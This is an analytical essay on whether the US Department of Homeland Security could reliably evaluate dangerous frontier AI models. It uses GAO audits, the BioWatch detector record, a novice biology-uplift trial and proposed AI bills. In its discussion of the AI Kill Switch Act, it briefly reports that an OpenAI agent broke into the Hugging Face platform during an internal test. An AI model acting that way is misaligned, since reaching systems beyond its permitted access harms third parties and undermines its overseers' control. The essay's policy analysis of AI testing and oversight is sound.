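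The level of a risk depends on both the size of the harm and its likelihood, and none of the 17 assessments measured both. Suppose a water company is worried about two risks from its AI software. Billing errors have a 50 percent chance of happening in a year and would cost $200,000, so their expected cost is $100,000. An attacker who changes the chemical dose would cause $100 million in harm. If the attack has a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a year, its expected cost is $500,000, but if the chance is 1 in 2,000, its expected cost is only $50,000. A company that knows only the size of each harm can't tell which risk is greater or how much to spend on preventing an attack.

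### How much of the fault was DHS's

The agencies explained to GAO that the order gave them only 90 days, and that less than two months remained when DHS sent out the template in December 2023. Most also said that AI was changing quickly and that there was little data about its uses and risks. GAO also called the incomplete guidance a key contributing factor.

The results in the table suggest that the guidance mattered most. At least 15 of the 17 assessments did everything GAO looked for on the three activities the guidance covered, but none did on the three it left out or covered only in part. A short deadline would more likely have produced gaps in all six activities. A lack of data better explains the missing likelihoods, since AI failures of this kind have hardly ever happened, though one assessment did include likelihood. But it can't explain why ten of the assessments made no attempt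 to match their safety measures to risks. Doing so requires no statistics, only a column in a table, and DHS's template didn't include one.

The other agencies share the blame, since they could have noticed that a risk assessment without likelihood was incomplete. But DHS led 11 of the 16 sectors by MeriTalk's count, more than any other department. GAO did not say which agency wrote which assessment, but none of the 17 assessments measured the level of risk, so DHS's own did not either.

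The infrastructure assessments mostly avoided probabilities, while the 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment relied too heavily on fixed ones. Different parts of DHS produced these assessments, and estimating how often a new technology will fail is difficult for anybody. Still, to assess AI models, DHS would need an approach between the two, such as giving a range of likelihoods and the reasons for it.

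In April 2024, DHS published safety guidelines for companies that run infrastructure. In August, CISA issued a new template that asked agencies to match safety measures to uses of AI and suggested rating risks with percentages or rankings. GAO found that the template closed most of the gaps in the earlier guidance but still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. According to CISA officials, a DHS framework published that November covered the size of the harm but not its likelihood.

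GAO wanted DHS to close the remaining gaps before the next round of assessments in January 2025, and DHS agreed. That month, Trump revoked the order that required the assessments. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, and DHS expected to finish by March 31, 2027, more than two years after the audit. DHS explained that the White House had paused the wider infrastructure policy for a review. This reasonably explains much of the delay, but the review did not prevent DHS from adding likelihood to its assessment template.

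DHS's Inspector General viewed the department's governance of its own AI use more favorably. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the Inspector General praised DHS for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but also listed 20 areas that needed work.

Neither GAO nor the Inspector General examined whether DHS could judge a frontier model, and a department that keeps poor records of its own software can still employ a few excellent evaluators. The infrastructure audit is the more relevant of GAO's two because, like a judgment about a dangerous model, it involved reasoning about how severe and how likely the harm would be.

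### Who tests frontier models now

CAISI does most of the federal government's assessment of frontier AI models. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That total doesn't show how many of the evaluations concerned biology or how thorough they were. GAO also tested four chatbots in 2026, but not on biological scenarios.

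The agreements CAISI signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 allow testing in classified settings, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. This partly solves the secrecy problem that the DHS report faced, because government scientists can ask a model about the steps that worry them most without publishing the questions. The developers still have to agree to take part, so CAISI depends on their cooperation much as NBIC depends on other agencies.

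CAISI can get expertise it lacks from the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which NIST's AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. The initial members came from the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department, including its laboratories; DHS, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health, Defense One (2024) reported. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department.

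DHS therefore has a supporting role in federal model testing. CISA is the only part of the department that Defense One named, which suggests that at least some of DHS's contribution concerns cyberattacks. On biology, the taskforce can draw on the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department's laboratories, which have far more working scientists than the CWMD Office had. DHS, which has assessed biological threats since 2004, can add knowledge of attackers, targets and emergency response. Evaluators need this knowledge when they decide whose abilities to worry about.

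Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor, now leads the White House's new Super Intelligence Force. His job includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats," according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* (SI stands for superintelligence). It isn't clear what part DHS will have in the force or in the AI bills before Congress. A plan for responding to a biological attack would almost certainly need FEMA, the DHS agency that manages disasters and now runs BioWatch. DHS would then manage some of the consequences of a dangerous model, while other agencies decided which models were dangerous.

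The government also has not settled who should make that decision. In May 2026 the commentator Zvi wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful model then available and fighting the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge.

### Callahan's warning about government capacity

Callahan, who has since left the government, argues in *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026) that collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now.

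The history of Callahan's former office supports her argument. The 2024 report depended on people who knew both the weapons and the companies, and DHS has since dispersed them. The money for chemical and biological work still exists, but her staff's contacts with developers probably belonged to individuals, so some will likely be lost in the move. NBIC's ties with its partners weakened in much the same way after the 2017 reorganization. Callahan does have a stake in the matter, because she led the office that DHS closed.

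However, the government's agreements with developers grew from two to five between 2024 and 2026, and more agencies joined TRAINS, so its ability to test models has probably increased even as DHS's ability to advise on them has declined. Not all of DHS's technical work has shrunk either. NBIC's budget rose, and the Science and Technology Directorate is running its prize for detection algorithms. Whether the change weakened the government overall depends on whether the testers at CAISI can still get the knowledge of threats that DHS used to keep in one office.

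In September 2026, President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and worried instead about failing to "win AI," Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. Supporters of this view think that slowing American companies would give China the lead. This argument against delay and regulation doesn't directly answer Callahan, because a government can hire biologists without slowing anyone down. The two positions conflict only if the experts' tests delay a model's release. The Trump administration has kept CAISI and expanded its testing, which suggests that it doesn't think evaluation itself slows companies down.

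In *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay on government control of AI, Leicht raises an objection that applies more directly to Callahan's proposal. He accepts that the security risks are real and that governments will take more control of frontier AI, but he fears that trusting them blindly would concentrate power and leave the technology to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees." On this view, a more capable government is not necessarily safer, because it matters who employs the experts and whether they can report a finding their superiors dislike, as DHS's scientists did in 2018 with the BD21 triggers.

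## How far the record carries over to AI models

Some of the problems with BioWatch's replacements, such as detectors that broke down on subway platforms, have no counterpart in testing an AI model. Much of the rest came from poor judgment. DHS chose equipment before deciding what it needed the equipment to do, and officials described results more favorably than the data supported. A department could make the same mistakes just as easily when testing software.

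DHS already shares responsibility for one kind of model test. The June 2, 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and DHS 60 days to create a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack computers. DHS takes part through CISA, its cybersecurity agency. The order does not assign anyone to test models for biological risk.

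### Choosing the threat and getting the model

DHS did not update BioWatch's list of target organisms to reflect its own 2017 threat assessment. If it evaluated AI models the same way, it might keep testing whether they help complete beginners after the greater danger had shifted to people with some training.

The evaluator then needs a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the developer can supply. Agencies gave NBIC finished reports but kept most of their raw data, so its analysts mostly told specialists what they already knew. A developer could likewise hand over a summary of its own tests and keep the unrestricted model.

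So far CAISI has had more success getting models from developers than NBIC had getting data from other agencies. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). This access is also easier to get, because only a few companies make frontier models and they don't face the privacy rules that stopped the CDC from sharing patient data. NBIC's difficulties are therefore weak evidence that DHS couldn't get access to models. But one agency was wary of giving NBIC data because DHS enforces the law, and AI companies would be wary for the same reason if Congress gave DHS the power to fine them.

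### A trial with 153 novices

Like BioWatch's testers, evaluators who measure uplift have to use a harmless substitute. In the best public example, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges.

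From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Finding |
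|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the three core tasks (main outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significant |
| Grew cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant |
| Estimated success on a typical task | – | – | 1.42 times as likely with AI (range 0.74 to 2.62) |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, which is too few to estimate the difference between the groups precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of their success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

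The researchers expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to succeed, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, evaluators would need about 320 people in each group, or roughly 100,000 hours of laboratory time if each person attended every session. The Gen-3 tests had the same problem with rare false positives.

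Two DHS offices could quote this trial accurately and still report opposite conclusions. One could say that AI did not help novices finish the work, while the other could cite the estimate for a typical task, which puts the probability that AI helps at about 86 percent. Something similar happened when two offices hired Sandia to study Gen-3 and preferred different scores. Hong and colleagues reduced this problem by registering their main outcome before participants began and by describing the estimate for a typical task as an analysis they added afterwards, but an agency could still quote whichever result suited it.

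The task was a far more realistic substitute than exam questions, but the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some steps. They also warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and participants could switch to either one. In the Gen-3 tests, a manufacturer's repeated adjustments to its product had caused delays. In this trial, the researchers allowed the changes deliberately so that participants would have the best models available, but the changes make it harder to say which model the result describes.

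The trial can also be used to check expert opinion, the main basis of DHS's 2024 report. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Both figures were much too high. The ratio between them, 2.25, is within the trial's confidence interval, so they may have underestimated how hard the work is while correctly estimating how much AI helps. DHS had no comparable results with which to check the opinions of the people it consulted.

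### Setting a threshold and announcing a result

In 2015, 12 years after first deploying BioWatch, DHS still had no performance requirement for Gen-2. The June order at least requires a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model," and leaves that determination to the NSA's director. But the agencies had only 60 days to design the benchmark, set the threshold and negotiate a voluntary framework with developers. When DHS staff had about six weeks to justify Gen-3, they produced a document they knew did not justify it.

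*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on August 4 that the framework was final, so the White House met its deadline or came close. According to Leicht, the administration then refused to publish it. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the safety measures officials were working out with companies were also secret. Officials have good reasons to hide test questions, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether they set the threshold before they saw any scores. GAO discovered the missing Gen-2 requirement because its auditors could ask for the document. Auditors with security clearances could ask for the equivalent document on the AI benchmark.

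Setting the threshold also means accepting some errors, because only a test that flagged every model would be certain never to miss a dangerous one. Mary Ellen Callahan, then head of the CWMD Office, told an audience at Georgia Tech that "you have to be right all the time," according to the university's *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America's Worst Day*. That attitude is natural for somebody defending against terrorists, but an evaluator can't adopt it as a rule.

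The last step is to act on the result, and officials may be tempted to announce good news early. In 2011 a DHS official said that Gen-3's field test had "worked well," which was fair for reliability in Chicago but left out the failure on sensitivity. Saying that a model "passed its evaluation" could mislead people in the same way, because it might mean only that a small trial found no significant difference. A trial with a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect will usually miss it. The early praise for Gen-3 did limited damage because DHS had not yet bought the machines and could still cancel, but if a company publishes a model's weights after an early assurance, nobody can undo the release.

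### Reasons to discount the record

An AI evaluator has no pumps to maintain, filters to collect or brake dust to deal with, and it may not have to write all its own tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of models' risk in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISI's successor, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). These differences are a good reason to set aside Gen-3's breakdowns and operating costs, but not its missing requirements. A department that buys a ready-made benchmark still has to decide what score would be alarming and whether the questions match the threat. DHS based Gen-3's sensitivity requirement on what it thought the technology could achieve, and it could as easily base its definition of danger on whatever a benchmark measures.

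Testing software is also much faster. Evaluators can run a set of questions in hours and repeat it the next day, so they can fix mistakes that took BioWatch years to notice. DHS's biometric rallies benefited from similar feedback, but the testers there knew who every volunteer was. An AI evaluator who sees a high biology score can't look up whether the model would help somebody make a weapon. Finding out even approximately takes a trial like the one in Boston, which kept people in the laboratory for 58 days. Under the June order, developers give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners. A House bill, the American AI Security Act, would make reviews mandatory and allow 30 days with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Even with the extension, a 58-day trial would leave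 two days to recruit volunteers and analyze the results. Quick tests will therefore decide most cases, and somebody will have to run slower trials alongside them to learn whether the quick tests predict how much a model would help.

Defenders of DHS can also point out that few of the people who planned Gen-3 in 2009 would help evaluate a model in 2027. This is a strong objection to treating old failures as permanent, but it is weaker for the missing Gen-2 requirement, which outlasted several changes of management. It also assumes that DHS could find the right people. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) reports that most of the expertise needed in an AI security crisis is outside government, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found technical knowledge of advanced AI concentrated in a handful of companies. CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third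 acting director, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reported that one of the bills, the BRIDGE AI Act, would have CISA try to recruit specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies. Such recruits could improve DHS's work considerably, but the plan is still only a proposal.

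National laboratories and CAISI would do the actual testing of AI models, but the BioWatch record still applies because outside laboratories tested BioWatch too, and mostly did it well. Los Alamos and Dugway could measure what a detector found, but they could not tell DHS how much it needed to find. Even excellent laboratories will give DHS vague answers about AI models if it asks vague questions.

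CAISI's position has also become less secure. The government has renamed it CAISSI, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that a White House office has asked the center's staff to report to that office informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Either way, DHS can't assume that the center will always be available to supply the competence DHS lacks.

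Auditors mainly examine troubled projects, so their reports can't show how often DHS's projects fail. This is less of a problem for BioWatch and NBIC, which were the department's two national programs for detecting biological threats and were not singled out for failing. But starting an assessment of DHS's competence with them instead of the biometric rallies still biases it toward a negative answer.

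### How much should three failures change the estimate?

A made-up example can show how these objections affect the conclusion. Suppose that somebody who knows nothing about DHS's history gives it a 50 percent chance of being capable, meaning that it could produce a reliable judgment about a dangerous model. Suppose also that capable agencies fail at projects like Gen-3 half the time, because the projects are hard, and that other agencies fail 90 percent of the time. After one failure, the chance that DHS is capable is:

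(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25 / 0.70 ≈ 36 percent

One failure doesn't prove much, since a capable agency would often have failed as well. If Gen-3, BD21 and NBIC were three independent failures, each would count in full:

(0.5 × 0.5³) / (0.5 × 0.5³ + 0.5 × 0.9³) = 0.0625 / 0.427 ≈ 15 percent

But the three cases are not independent. Gen-3 and BD21 were attempts at the same task in the same dirty city air. Once Gen-3 had failed, even a capable department would probably have struggled with BD21. DHS had written down the lessons of Gen-3, though, and still announced a deployment date for BD21 too early, a mistake a capable department would have been less likely to make. NBIC had no detectors, but privacy laws and the reluctance of other agencies would have held back any organization in its place. The CWMD Office ran both NBIC and the BD21 program, so its weaknesses could have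 hurt both. Much of the evidence on all three also comes from one auditor, GAO, which applied similar standards each time.

To allow for this, suppose that after failing at Gen-3, a capable department would also fail at BD21 80 percent of the time, and any other department 95 percent of the time. Suppose the figures for NBIC are 70 and 90 percent. The three failures together then lower the estimate to 27 percent instead of 15.

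That figure still assumes that spotting germs and judging AI models require the same ability. If there is only an even chance that they do, and the record otherwise has nothing to do with AI, the estimate is halfway between 27 and 50 percent.

| Assumption | Chance that DHS is capable |
|---|---|
| Before looking at the record | 50% |
| One failure | 36% |
| Three independent failures | 15% |
| Three overlapping failures | 27% |
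| Three overlapping failures, with an even chance that they are irrelevant | 38% |

With these last assumptions, a reader who began with 80 percent confidence would end at about 70, and one who began at 20 percent would end at about 14. The starting point matters more than the record. Anyone who says BioWatch proves that DHS can't assess AI is either treating the failures as independent and fully relevant or had little confidence in the department to begin with.

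The result also depends on counting NBIC as a failure. Most of the agencies interviewed in 2023 used its reports, although there is little evidence that it gives early warning. In the version with three independent failures, counting NBIC as a success would raise the estimate from 15 to 61 percent. The jump is so large because, in the example, agencies that aren't capable succeed only one time in ten, so any success is strong evidence of capability. That gives too much weight to success at an easy task. Testing face recognition is easier than judging a dangerous model, so suppose that a capable department would run the biometric rallies well 90 percent of the time and any other department 60 percent. The rallies' success would then raise the 38 percent in the table to about 48 percent.

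None of these percentages is a measurement, but changing them one at a time shows which disagreements matter. Whether BD21 was a separate failure matters less than whether NBIC was a failure at all or whether managing detectors uses the same skills as evaluating models.

### Four roles DHS could hold

Federal agencies can contribute to assessing AI models in several ways, and DHS's history is not equally relevant to all of them.

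| Role | What DHS would decide | Closest precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Lead assessor | Whether a model is too dangerous | Gen-2, Gen-3, the 2006 risk assessment |
| Supplier of threat information | Who might misuse a model, and how | NBIC, the 2006 risk assessment |
| Funder of national laboratories | Which questions the laboratories answer | Sandia's and Los Alamos's work on BioWatch |
| User of others' results | How to prepare for a dangerous model | BioWatch cities' response plans |

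The record counts most heavily against making DHS the lead assessor, because that role requires a threshold and DHS has repeatedly put off writing one. Most published proposals also give the job to other agencies. Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would examine models, including whether they could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would put CAISI into law. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* recommends that Congress give more money and authority to CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. In mid-2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could evaluate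 models for CBRN risks, according to Horizon. OpenAI and others in the industry would prefer a civilian agency to the NSA, but they have argued for CAISI, not DHS.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let DHS order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Lieu says the bill is needed to prevent "catastrophic harm," according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in committee in November, but that House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post and he wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

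Deciding whether to shut down an AI system would resemble deciding how to respond to a BioWatch alarm. Officials would have to act within hours on unclear evidence, and a mistake would be harmful either way. BioWatch cities hesitated in that position, and as of 2012 none had ever ordered an evacuation because of a result. Writing down in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown would help. The bill would give DHS 90 days to write its first rules, the same time agencies had for the infrastructure assessments that left out the likelihood of harm.

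The bill's definitions have a similar weakness. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. These limits reflect the size of the business rather than how dangerous the system's abilities are, and they would exclude a system that went on sale this year because it earned nothing last year. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The law might not have covered that attack, because it began in an internal test of an unreleased model.

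DHS has a stronger case for supplying information about threats, because it knows more than model developers about how attacks and disasters unfold. The administration's AI Action Plan recommended that DHS lead a center for sharing information on AI threats, with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office taking part, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. NBIC's history suggests that a voluntary center would soon be summarizing news its members already had. The Kill Switch Act might help DHS more in this role than in shutting down AI systems, because it would require companies to report serious incidents to DHS within 15 days, whereas NBIC never had the power to demand data. Analysts receiving the reports would still need to avoid the main error of the 2006 risk assessment, which assumed that attackers would not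 change their plans in response to defenses.

DHS could pay the Energy Department's laboratories to run trials. They have biologists, classified facilities and experience with weapons, and DHS has worked with them since it created BioWatch. The studies that disappointed GAO were not badly done. Sandia answered the question DHS had asked, but DHS had not asked whether the real network would detect an attack. DHS could therefore do well as a funder if an independent group reviewed each question before the work began. The Energy Department could fund the same trials itself, though, so DHS would have to contribute something more, most likely its knowledge of attackers.

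The least demanding role for DHS is to use what others find. If the NSA or CAISI concluded that a model made some kind of attack easier, FEMA could change its plans and CISA could warn the operators of power and water systems. BioWatch's record is mildly encouraging, since local officials learned to combine a weak signal with other information and make decisions together. But officials would need to know what a result meant, which will be difficult if CAISI no longer publishes its research.

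The June order tells CISA to help hospitals, banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026) describes a separate bill for a $100 million pilot in which CISA would give infrastructure operators free access to such models. This could be valuable, since a small water company can't afford its own security experts. But CISA also helps design the benchmark that measures how dangerous the models are. The DHS office that wanted new radiation portals also tested them, and the tests turned out to be biased. Congress could avoid repeating that arrangement by letting CISA distribute the models while the NSA or another agency tests them.
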